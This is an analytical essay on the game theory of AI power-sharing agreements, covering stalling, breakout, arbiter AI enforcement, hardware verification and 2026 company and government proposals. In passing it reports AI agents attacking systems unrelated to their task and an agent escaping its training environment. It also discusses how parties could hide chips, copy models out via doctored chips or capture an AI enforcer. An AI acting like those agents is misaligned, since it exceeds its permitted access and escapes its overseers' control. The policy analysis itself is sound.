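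Before signing, a leader could act on these incentives by stalling. After signing, it could prepare in secret or openly break out.

### Stalling before signature

Suppose the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning Forethought's contest for 10,000 units, and both sides have logarithmic values. Within a year, news will move the leader's chance to either 95 or 45 percent, with equal probability. The two sides will split the surplus evenly whenever they sign. If they sign today, the leader gets about 5,310 units and the laggard 4,690. If they wait, the leader will get about 8,150 after good news and 4,950 after bad news. Although the leader is risk-averse, it values waiting as much as a guaranteed 6,360 units, so it stalls. The laggard values waiting at only about 3,050 units, so it would like to sign at once.

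Forethought finds the same pattern more generally. If the rule for dividing the surplus is fixed, the laggard wants an early deal and the leader has reason to hold out. But the laggard can offer the leader a larger share to sign now. In the example, the two sides together value waiting at about 9,410 units, so signing today saves roughly 590. If the leader gets 6,500 units now and the laggard keeps the remaining 3,500, both do better than by waiting. Stalling then gets the leader a larger share but doesn't prevent a deal.

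This works only if the shares are negotiable. If the laggard offers only an even split and leaves the offer open, the leader loses nothing by waiting. It can take the 5,000 units after bad news and race after good news. The laggard could threaten to withdraw the offer, but the leader has little reason to believe the threat. Even with a 55 percent chance of winning after bad news for the leader, the laggard would still prefer an even split to a race.

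Waiting also makes most sense for a leader that believes neither its own AI nor its rivals can do it much harm in the meantime. If the year of delay carried even a 2.1 percent chance of a catastrophe no worse than losing, the leader in the first example would do better to accept 5,310 units today. A serious threat of sabotage would have a similar effect.

### Enforcement improves while the surplus shrinks

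A leader can also honestly argue for delay on the grounds that the arbiter will be better next year. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that, with serious effort, governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years. They would install special-purpose hardware there and build a data centre that both sides trusted to run checks without exposing secrets. *Introducing Plan A* expects the monitoring technology for Plan A to take only a year or two. Friedman is less hopeful because the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. All of this concerns monitoring, and nobody has a comparable schedule for an AI that could enforce its findings.

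The parties therefore have the most to gain from a deal when they are least able to enforce one. By the time they can enforce it reliably, the leader may know it doesn't need a deal.

Suppose an arbiter built today would have an 80 percent chance of working, and one built next year 95 percent. If the arbiter failed, a party would be as badly off as if it had lost. The leader has a 70 percent chance of winning now, and that chance will change as before. The table uses the logarithmic scale, on which winning is worth 4 and losing 0.

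| What the parties do | Worth to the leader | Worth to the laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Race, with no deal ever | 2.80 | 1.20 |
| Sign today for an even split, under today's arbiter | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| Wait a year, then sign for an even split only if the leader still wants one | 3.66 | 1.86 |
| Agree today that the leader gets 7,100 units, under next year's arbiter | 3.66 | 3.29 |

The leader would rather sign today than race, but it would much rather wait. This time the laggard can't offer it enough to sign early. Even an offer of all 10,000 units would be worth only 3.2 to the leader, less than waiting, because the arbiter has a one in five chance of failing.

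They could instead sign today and let the arbiter take over next year, as in the last row. That suits both until the news arrives. If the news is good for the leader, racing becomes worth 3.80 while the agreement is still worth 3.66, so the leader leaves. Giving the leader a larger share doesn't solve this, because an arbiter that fails 5 percent of the time can offer at most 3.80.

The leader needs some other reason to keep its word during the year in between, though in this example the reason needn't be very strong. The leader will stay if leaving would cut its chance of winning from 95 percent to 91 percent. Losing access to allied chip factories might be enough, and so might having its newest data centres within a rival's reach.

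Governments could also narrow the gap by building verification tools before they need them. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that government and industry form a consortium to develop verification technology, including a fully verifiable data centre. It also recommends extending the American lead to gain time, but that would make an even bargain harder to reach by widening the difference between the two sides' odds.

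Political will may also come late. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the team behind the plan expects governments to become more willing to act as AI's effects grow, but warns that secret projects are much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has started to speed up its own development.

### Secret work after signature

A leader that has signed can keep to the terms in public while preparing in private. It can improve its chances enough to make an open breakout attractive without building a superintelligence in secret.

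Plan A estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence (quoted under *Additional research for Plan A*). This is an 80 percent interval, which leaves a one in five chance that the true figure lies outside it. China is behind the United States in this scenario, so an American project that hid the same fraction of its own chips as China did would have several times as much computing power.

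*Introducing Plan A* reports a calculation that a hidden project with 1.5 percent of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But that estimate depends on how much computing power a dangerous AI needs. If researchers found a far more efficient method, a few hidden chips might be enough. One commenter on *AI 2040* wants each government to station officials in the other's laboratories and keep the research from the public. Another replies that both governments would then know about any such method, and each could use it without the other noticing. After that, the deal would hold only if both were too afraid of their own AI to run it.

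Inspectors can catch large-scale tampering with chips more easily than small-scale tampering. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that inspectors take apart about one in every thousand finished chips. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one doctored chip if a state had doctored 1,000, and a 95 percent chance if it had doctored 3,000. But a state might need only one doctored chip to copy a powerful model out of the protected system, and the inspectors would almost certainly miss it.

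A state could also claim that a shipment of chips had gone missing. Its rivals couldn't tell whether it was lying, and they would be very unlikely to bomb its data centres over it. Aarne and Petrie propose chips that need a regularly renewed licence to run, so that missing ones stop working.

Small violations are generally hard to punish because the available punishments are often too severe for anyone to believe they would be used. Forethought imagines each side giving AI systems the authority to retaliate automatically and in proportion to the offence. Each side could also install systems that would damage its own assets if its government cheated. In both cases, each side would have to verify that its rival's systems would act as promised, so the parties would face the inspection problem again.

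### When breaking out pays

Let *d* be the chance that an open breakout succeeds. The leader does better by breaking out when

*d* · u(winning) + (1 − *d*) · u(punishment) > u(share)

If the split is even and punishment leaves the leader with one unit, a leader with linear values expects to do better by breaking out when *d* is above 0.5, and one with logarithmic values when *d* is above about 0.92. These are also the highest odds at which each leader would accept an even split in the first place, because the leader faces the same gamble in both cases.

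| Leader's values and share | Breakout pays above this *d* if failure leaves 1 unit | If failure leaves 2,500 units |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 5,000 units | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Linear, 9,000 units | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Logarithmic, 5,000 units | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Logarithmic, 9,000 units | 0.99 | 0.92 |

A lenient arbiter is therefore dangerous. If a failed breakout cost the leader only half of its 5,000 units, even a strongly risk-averse leader would attempt one if the odds of success were better than even. If the arbiter simply restored the original terms after a failure, the leader would lose nothing by trying.

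Giving the leader a larger share makes it more loyal but makes the laggard less so. A laggard with only 1,000 units would break out when *d* exceeds 0.75 if its values were logarithmic, or 0.1 if they were linear. The arbiter can tolerate this only if the laggard is much weaker.

The arbiter has to keep *d* below the threshold for as long as the deal lasts, because the leader can choose when to act. If *d* is 0.3 for nine years and 0.95 in the tenth, the leader will wait for the tenth. The leader will also act on its own estimate of *d*, which may be wrong. A government that mistakenly believes it has found a flaw in the arbiter will attack even though the arbiter would defeat it, and the result could be a war.

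The danger from its own AI gives the leader another reason not to break out. Suppose that even a breakout that beats the arbiter carries a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe as bad as the punishment. The linear leader with half the prize would then need about a 63 percent chance of beating the arbiter for a breakout to be worthwhile, up from 50 percent. The logarithmic leader wouldn't break out even if it were certain of beating the arbiter, and a catastrophe risk of 8 percent would be enough to deter it.

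A leader that can capture the arbiter may not have to fight it. Forethought observes that an enforcer strong enough to bind great powers would be the most valuable thing in the world to capture. This is one reason a world police force has never been feasible. Forethought hopes that joint design could make an AI enforcer tamper-proof, but a leader with better AI than its rival would have the best chance of finding any remaining weakness.

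### Chips that keep an agreement

Aarne and Petrie give the most worked-out model of defection from an AI agreement. They study AI chips with a built-in security processor, which can either prove what the chip has been doing or refuse to run forbidden work. In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If winning is worth *V*, the race ends in catastrophe with probability *q*, and the first side to defect wins a safe race with probability *d*, then defecting pays when

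*V* × (1 − *q*) × *d* > 1

They suggest 1.5 for *V* and 0.1 for *q*, so the defector needs a better than 74 percent chance of winning. They acknowledge that the result is sensitive to *V*. For Forethought's leaders with an even split, *V* would be about 1.08 with logarithmic values and 2 with linear ones. At *V* = 2, a 56 percent chance is enough.

If catastrophe is likely enough, defecting is never worthwhile in this model. The paper gives the cutoff as *q* > 1/*V*, but its own inequality implies *q* > 1 − 1/*V*. With *V* at 1.5, that lowers the cutoff from about 67 percent to about 33 percent.

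Aarne and Petrie also apply the model to the decision to sign, and argue that even a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might join. With their own example values, that leader would narrowly refuse, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, compared with 1 for signing. The leader would sign if the laggard offered terms 8 percent better, or if the leader put the chance of catastrophe at 17 percent or more.

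Two of the model's assumptions make agreements look more stable than they are. First, the model treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74 percent threshold would fall to about 68 percent. Second, the model holds *q* fixed however far ahead the defector gets. Aarne and Petrie admit that this is unrealistic, since a side that was certain to win could slow down and use some of its lead to work on safety.

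Aarne and Petrie's comparison of two kinds of agreement poses a problem for an arbiter. In the first kind, the chips only report their activity. If one side defects, the other can see it and start racing almost immediately, so the defector gains little and *d* stays near 0.5. In the second kind, the chips block forbidden work. A state that secretly found a way around this could race while its rival's chips were still restricted. If changing the rules needed every party's signature, the cheating state could also veto the fix. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect verification-only agreements to be more stable in most cases.

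If one party escapes the control of an arbiter that can switch off data centres, its rivals are still restrained. The arbiter could be designed to release the other parties' chips as soon as it detected a breakout, but then a false alarm would set everyone racing. Binding rules are better than relying on rivals to respond if a few hours of cheating could do irreparable damage, because the response would come too late. In 2025 Aarne and Petrie did not find such rapid damage particularly plausible.

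### The handover

When the parties sign, the arbiter has no power yet. A leader that breaks out then returns to the original race, so *d* is about the same as its original chance of winning, *p*. A logarithmic leader with *p* = 0.7 therefore starts well below its threshold of 0.92. The danger is that *d* will rise during the handover, when the parties have given up some of their power and the arbiter can't yet use it.

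Suppose a party's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the total strength of everyone able to fight. The leader has 70 units of strength, of which it hides 10, and the laggard has 30. Both hand over 90 percent of what they have declared, which leaves the leader with 16 units, the laggard with 3 and the arbiter with 81. If the arbiter can use its units, a breakout has a 16 percent chance of success. If it can't, the leader faces only the laggard and has an 84 percent chance. If both hand over 97 percent and the arbiter still can't use its units, the leader's chance rises to about 93 percent, and even the logarithmic leader should break out.

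The 10 hidden units hardly matter at the start, but they become decisive as everything else disappears. The deterrent in *AI 2027*'s fictional swap avoids this problem only because the new AI can already command the systems it has received.

Transferring power in stages helps if each stage begins only after the arbiter has shown that it can use the powers it already has. The parties might let it inspect data centres first, then give it the power to switch off chips, and hand over weapons last. But this takes time, which the leader may use to pull ahead. The leader can also stall at each stage by insisting that the last test was inconclusive.

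### Keeping the balance as both sides grow

Forethought suggests that the parties could grow in proportion and punish small departures from the agreed balance. This works only if each can see the other's strength, no single act of cheating can be decisive, and both value future cooperation more than a quick gain. Arms-control treaties such as SALT and START relied on similar conditions. But Forethought worries that the technology needed to break away might be easy to accumulate in secret.

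The balance can also fail without cheating. *Introducing Plan A* gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150 percent a year while China's grows by 100 percent. After ten years, the American economy would have grown ninefold relative to China's. Plan A proposes a shared limit on AI-driven growth, but this would require the faster-growing side to give up much more than its rival.

Another way to keep *d* low is to leave both sides open to attack, as Plan A does with the data centres built under the deal. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an otherwise critical essay, lists this as a strength of the plan because a defector would destroy the advantage it was trying to seize. If everything built since the signing were destroyed, both sides would be roughly back where they started, so leaving would be no more attractive to the leader than refusing to sign had been, however much the leader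 had grown in the meantime.

Friedman objects that vulnerability can invite an attack. The owner of nuclear submarines can wait to find out whether a warning is real, because the submarines can survive a first strike. Data centres within a rival's reach can't survive one, so in a crisis each side may feel pressure to strike or seize the other's before it loses its own. An arbiter that alone could trigger the data centres' destruction would reduce this pressure, provided neither side could reach them by ordinary military means, which rules out sites on a rival's border.

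### What Plan A's own authors expect

Plan A has no arbiter, but its authors have estimated how likely rivals are to sign a demanding AI agreement and keep it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising the 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, report that they give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Friedman reports a range of 3 to 15 percent for the individual authors, and an estimate that such a deal would have about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

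Together these figures imply a 2 to 10 percent chance that a deal of this kind starts and is still intact a decade later. If the risk of failure is constant, a 48 percent chance over ten years works out to a little over 6 percent a year and 73 percent over 20 years. Plan A is meant to finish its work in about a decade, so the later risk matters less for it than for an arbiter that has to guard a permanent division of resources. The 48 percent estimate covers every cause of failure, including changes of government and disputes over unrelated matters, so it doesn't show how often the leader would be the one to leave.

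The leader should care as much about what happens after a failure as about how likely failure is. If a collapse restarted the original race, a leader with logarithmic utility would still accept an even split with *p* as high as 0.92, despite the 48 percent risk of collapse. If a collapse left it as badly off as losing, it would sign only with *p* below about 0.48. Plan A is meant to be reversible if it fails, whereas a leader that has handed its weapons to an arbiter is much closer to the second case.

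Friedman takes the low estimates as a sign of what is wrong with the plan. He argues that both governments might fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who inspects military sites. He adds that verification can show whether a state is complying today but gives it no reason to keep complying as power shifts. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the plan's authors, agrees that the plan is unlikely to happen. But according to Zvi (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt thinks it is worth pushing for because a partial or badly executed version would still help and could develop into a better one.

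### Small deals that expand

Friedman would rather start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. A leader risks little by signing such a deal, and if it cheats, its rival finds out before much is at stake. But a leader that plans to break out later has a strong reason to comply while the stakes are small. Years of compliance with minor rules are therefore weak evidence of what it would do with a decisive advantage within reach.

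The parties can also keep a deal small by limiting how long it lasts. Forethought suggests an agreement that covers only the resources likely to be useful in the next 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again towards the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know what Antarctica's resources would be worth. But whichever party is stronger at the renegotiation will dictate the new terms. If both sides foresee this, they may race to be the stronger one, and the original deal could break down.

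A guaranteed minimum for each side may be more promising. Suppose the parties guarantee each other only 1,000 units and race for the other 8,000. A logarithmic leader would accept this at any chance of winning up to about 98 percent, compared with 92 percent for an even split. It would also have little to gain by breaking the promise after winning, because it would already hold 9,000 units. If the leader's chance is 95 percent, the deal improves the laggard's position from the equivalent of fewer than 2 guaranteed units to about 1,100. A linear leader would still refuse if its chance of winning were above 50 percent. The race would also continue, along with any danger of catastrophe it brings.

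Someone would still have to make the winner hand over what it owed. An arbiter that could not stop either side from winning might also be too weak to enforce the agreement against the winner, so it would need some leverage that lasted after the race ended.

### Signing before anyone understands the terms

Some people would oppose an early agreement even if everyone kept it, because the signatories would be dividing vast wealth and power before they had time to think about what it was for. Forethought notes that societies don't let children sign long-term employment contracts, because children may not appreciate what they are giving up. It also cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders ended up with enormous fortunes.

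A leader can raise this objection sincerely, because its officials may not trust or understand the AI advice they are getting, and the country's values may change. Its rivals will have trouble telling such a leader from one that is stalling. They could test the leader's sincerity by offering terms that leave room for later changes of mind, which a sincere leader should welcome.

Forethought lists several safeguards, mostly for private deals. A society could cap the share of future resources that anyone may commit, for example at 10 percent. It could let deals settle who owns resources but not how the owners use them. The parties could also agree that a future AI model may cancel the deal if it finds that one of them seriously misjudged the terms, given what that party could have known at the time.

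The cancellation clause would be risky in a deal between great powers. It is meant to allow cancellation over mistakes in the original reasoning, but not over regret about how things turned out. A leader that had since pulled ahead would have a strong incentive to present its regret as a mistake, and would probably have the best AI lawyers to argue its case. A cap is harder to abuse because nobody has to judge anyone's reasoning.

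Forethought still concludes that early power-sharing deals between great powers are the most promising kind, though also the hardest to achieve. It expects two powers with different values to leave more room for comparison and later trade than a single ruler would. The case against early lock-in is also weaker if the alternative is a race that somebody wins, because the winner could impose permanent terms just as early, without anyone else having a say.

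## Who gives consent inside a company or a state

A few people decide whether a leading company or state signs, and they weigh their own prospects as well as those of their company or country. The consent condition, however, treats the company or state as a single decision-maker.

Suppose a president's country has an 80 percent chance of winning Forethought's contest for 10,000 units. On the logarithmic scale, an even split is worth 3.70 to the country and racing is worth 3.20, so the country should sign. But the president expects voters to punish any deal with the rival. If losing office would feel as bad as a loss of 0.6 on that scale, signing is worth only 3.10 to the president, who refuses. Conversely, a president who would gain 0.6 from being remembered as a peacemaker values signing at 4.30, and would accept the even split even if the country were certain to win, which is worth 4.00.

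Fearon mentioned that leaders may enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, but he did not model this. Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli modeled it in *Political Bias and War* (2007). They call a leader biased if the leader's share of the gains from war differs from their share of the costs. If neither leader is biased and both countries can make binding payments, they can always avoid war, but a strong enough bias makes that impossible.

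The same idea applies to an arbiter. Suppose a ruler with linear values could personally keep twice as large a share of the country's winnings from a race as of its gains from a deal, because the ruler's own security services would control the winning AI. With a 70 percent chance of victory, the country itself would accept a deal that gave it 7,000 of the 10,000 units. The ruler would need the deal to give the country 14,000 units, which is more than the total available.

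### Founders, shareholders and staff

Some founders can refuse a deal that most of their shareholders want. Fortune (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg owns 13 percent of Meta and controls 61 percent of the votes. If an arbiter raised such a company's value by $100 billion, the founder would gain $13 billion and lose sole control of the technology. A founder who valued that control at more than $13 billion would refuse, and the other shareholders, who stood to gain $87 billion, could not outvote him.

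Shareholders may also want a deal that is bad for the leading company. A fund that owns 5 percent of both the leader and a lagging rival gains $1.5 billion if an agreement lowers the leader's value by $50 billion and raises the rival's by $80 billion. The leader's founder and employees, who own little of the rival, would bear much of the loss.

Even a board with clear legal authority may be unable to use it. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom had shares to sell in a planned offering, threatened to leave, and Altman returned within a week. The board had no duty to maximise profits, but it could not run the company without its staff. A board that signed an arbiter agreement against its researchers' wishes could face the same threat, and the researchers could take what they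 knew to a company that had not signed.

### Presidents, senators, generals and autocrats

A government that accepted an arbiter would gain protection from its rivals but lose the freedom to respond to them as it liked. A president with two years left in office would immediately suffer the political damage from signing, while most of the benefit would come under later presidents.

In the United States, a treaty also needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block it. Suppose the country has a 70 percent chance of winning the race. Each senator would rather race than sign if that chance is above some threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly from 50 to 100 percent. Sixty senators would then prefer the deal, but it would fail because it needs 67 votes. It would pass only if the country's chance of winning fell to about 66 percent. In 1999 the Senate did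 vote down the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which President Clinton had signed three years earlier.

Robert Putnam argued in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) that opposition at home can help a negotiator, who can truthfully tell the other side that the legislature will accept nothing less. A leading state with a difficult Senate might therefore get a larger share, if it got a deal at all. A president could avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president could drop it, as Trump dropped the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, so a laggard would have good reason to insist on ratification.

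Legislators have their own reason to want an arbiter. A president who controlled the only superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over Congress and the courts as well as over foreign rivals. An arbiter that no president could command would protect legislators from that, although they would have to give up some of their power over war and spending.

Generals would be less likely to have to fight, but they would lose command of any weapons that the arbiter took over, along with budgets and careers built around those weapons. They usually attach conditions to their consent. In 1963 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported a treaty banning most nuclear tests on condition that the country kept testing underground, maintained its laboratories and stayed ready to resume the banned tests. Safeguards of that kind would be hard to allow under an arbiter. In the handover example, a breakout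 was likely to succeed because the leader had kept back 10 units of strength.

An autocrat who signs may risk a coup. Suppose a country has a 70 percent chance of winning, racing is worth 2.80, and an even split is worth 3.70. If colleagues might overthrow the ruler for signing, and a deposed ruler gets nothing, the ruler should refuse once the risk of a coup exceeds about 24 percent. Hein Goemans found a related pattern in *War and Punishment* (2000). Rulers who were neither democratic nor fully repressive could expect exile, prison or death after even a modest defeat, so they tended to keep fighting wars that were going badly.

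But an autocrat also has more to lose personally from a rival's victory than most citizens, who might live about as well under the winner. If the arbiter guaranteed the regime's survival along with the country's borders, the ruler might accept far too small a share for the country. The other side's negotiators could exploit this by offering security to the ruler and little to anyone else.

### What a company can't sign away

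A company is subject to a government, which can order it to join an agreement, forbid it from joining, or take over its data centres. Courts can hold it to a contract with another company in the same country. Two American developers that wanted to slow down together might not need an arbiter AI, because their government could enforce the deal, as courts enforce arbitration in Powell's comparison.

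However, they would need that government's permission. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a pact to improve their products more slowly could look like such an agreement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support. He does not say which laws make them so, but competition law is the obvious candidate.

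A company cannot surrender weapons it does not own. If OpenAI and a Chinese developer put their data centres under a shared arbiter, both countries' armies would stay outside the deal, and either government could seize its own company's models and keep using them. An agreement between companies in different countries therefore depends on both governments' willingness to leave it alone.

States can hand over weapons, but no higher authority can make them keep an agreement afterwards. A company close to a decisive advantage would be in much the same position if it had become too powerful for its government to control. The government would have to impose the agreement while it still could.

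### OpenAI's promise to step aside

No leading developer has come closer to promising to give up a race than OpenAI did in its 2018 charter. OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start helping, any value-aligned and safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a rival with a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

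OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing applies when OpenAI is behind, so it doesn't show whether a leader would consent to anything. A party that is behind gives up little by stopping. In Forethought's analysis, a party with logarithmic utility would stop racing in return for 1 percent of the prize, even if it had an equal chance of winning. The charter did not reserve any share for OpenAI, but it said that OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to succeed. An organisation that believed this would value a safe rival's victory almost as much as its own, so its enmity towards that rival, in the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, would be close to zero.

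OpenAI has since acquired investors who would lose a great deal if a rival won. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the company's restructuring, argued in *An Open Letter* that the charter ranked competitive and financial goals below the charitable purpose, and that the nonprofit had a legally enforceable duty to put the public before investors. OpenAI restructured anyway. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company removed "safely" from its mission statement at the same time.

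The 2018 charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. But OpenAI had published new principles that April, and Euronews (2026) found nothing in them about stepping aside for another project. OpenAI now warns instead against a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-minded developer, took the record on Epoch AI's index in the autumn of 2026, and OpenAI kept competing. This did not break the charter's promise to step aside, because a high score falls far short of a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI. OpenAI also decides for itself which rivals count as value-aligned and when they are close, so it would be hard to show that it had broken the promise.

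### The pacing proposals of 2026

The later proposals come from leading AI companies, and their main argument is that even the winner of the race would be in danger. In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to slow their improvement of AI because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

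His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators get the same kind of access to a company as its employees. Next, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. This is a real concession because pacing, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, depends on how quickly cheating is detected, and evaluators can speed up detection. But they can only verify and report, and the company may limit what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment.

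Amodei's plan is for the leader to reduce *q*, the chance of catastrophe, without reducing *p*, its chance of winning. He writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) adds that a pause would be infeasible and undesirable, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that the United States should keep its export controls while it talks to China. An arbiter would have to offer China a share or some protection in return for its restraint, whereas Amodei's plan offers it only a lower risk of disaster.

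On 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. A company that believed its own methods were safe could say the same and still race to build superintelligence, so the statement does not by itself show that OpenAI would give it up.

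The proposal leaves out almost everything that would make it binding. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, goes a little too far in calling it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, because a moving limit can still hold a company back if somebody else decides when it moves. Altman and Brockman do not say who would decide.

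OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, the measure behind the loss curves that both companies published. Kaplan replied on 4 December that he was eager to work on shared measures, but a developer held to a limit on perplexity could still make its models more capable through reinforcement learning. The dispute is technical, but each company also has a financial stake in it, since any measure will restrict some developers more than others. An arbiter could not enforce a limit until the parties had agreed on a measure.

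By then, six of the companies had signed a 29 September accord with President Trump on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

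OpenAI looks to national governments for binding rules. It said in June that democratic governments must ultimately decide the rules and safeguards, according to MLex's *OpenAI says democratic governments need to determine AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends that countries adopt compatible national frameworks and share findings about risks through trusted channels. The principle that people must stay in control may also count against an arbiter, because a superintelligent enforcer that no government could overrule is close to what Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build.

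### Washington and Beijing

During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), China's official report, says the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Neither side gives up anything that affects its chance of winning, and both may become slightly less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Any leading state should accept such terms, whether its chance of winning is 50 or 99 percent, so the agreement is no evidence of whether either government would accept an arbiter.

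Even these terms leave unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due in November. On November 11th the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had been launched, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. The dialogue appears to have produced no agreement by early December.

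The American government has come close to rejecting an arbiter. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that the US-China dialogue on superintelligence must not drift towards global governance and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Trump stated the American aim more simply that month, saying "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

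China's language is warmer. Xi said at the summit that AI should always remain under human control, and his government called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In 2025 China also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. The difference in tone is roughly what the theory predicts, because a laggard has more to gain from shared institutions than a leader does. But China also wants to lead, and a 2017 government plan aimed to make it the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. China has not offered to put its AI programme under a shared enforcer either.

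In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) thinks that binding, enforceable agreements are probably not possible now. He wants each country to make its own AI safer for its own reasons and to share some of what it learns about testing. He also warns against trading safety measures for looser export controls, because a government that treats safety as a concession will do it badly. That is sensible advice for safety research, which needs sustained effort, but an arbiter would be entirely a trade, with each side giving up something it valued because the other did too.

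| Commitment or proposal | What the party gives up | Who judges compliance | What happens to a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter clause, 2018 | The right to compete with a safety-minded rival close to AGI | OpenAI | No penalty stated |
| Anthropic's outside evaluators, 2026 | Some of its secrecy | The evaluators | They report it |
| White House accord, 2026 | Some freedom over internal controls | Company boards and auditors | No legal penalty |
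| Altman and Brockman's limits, 2026 | Speed, at each threshold | Not stated | Not stated |
| US–China dialogue and channel, 2026 | Almost nothing | Nobody | No penalty |

### Concern and self-interest

Companies that call for limits on their own industry attract suspicion, and Amodei says Anthropic has been accused of hype and regulatory capture for supporting regulation. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Required audits and evaluators would be a small expense for OpenAI or Anthropic and a large one for a new company. In March 2023, Elon Musk incorporated an AI company and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

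Each proposal also suits the company that made it. OpenAI wants to limit how capable models become, which would let followers catch up while the leader waited at the limit. Amodei wants to limit the speed of progress, which would roughly preserve the companies' ranking. Anthropic held the record on Epoch AI's index that autumn, so it had more to gain from a limit on speed, and OpenAI from a limit on capability. This may be a coincidence, since the two companies had shared first place in October and OpenAI's models were improving quickly.

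Some evidence suggests that the companies are sincere. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment, and that the company says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Six weeks is nearly half of the 93 days by which the best Chinese open model trailed in early December. But Anthropic wanted the time partly to protect the new model from theft, which serves its business as well as safety, and OpenAI might have had to stop after the escape anyway.

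A better test would be how much of its lead a company would give up. If a deal eliminated a catastrophe risk of *q*, a developer that cared only about winning should accept a cut of up to the fraction *q* in its chance of winning. With *q* at 20 percent, which is within the range Amodei has given, a developer with a 50 percent chance of winning should accept a deal that lowers it to 40 percent. If the developer thought a safe victory by someone else was half as good as its own, it should accept a chance as low as 20 percent.

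None of the 2026 proposals would require the leader to sacrifice that much. Amodei could reply that no available deal would remove all the danger, and that he would not regard an authoritarian state's victory as half as good as Anthropic's. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission, and that setting an example works better for the company in front. The last point may well be true, but it would be just as convenient for a company that simply wanted to win.

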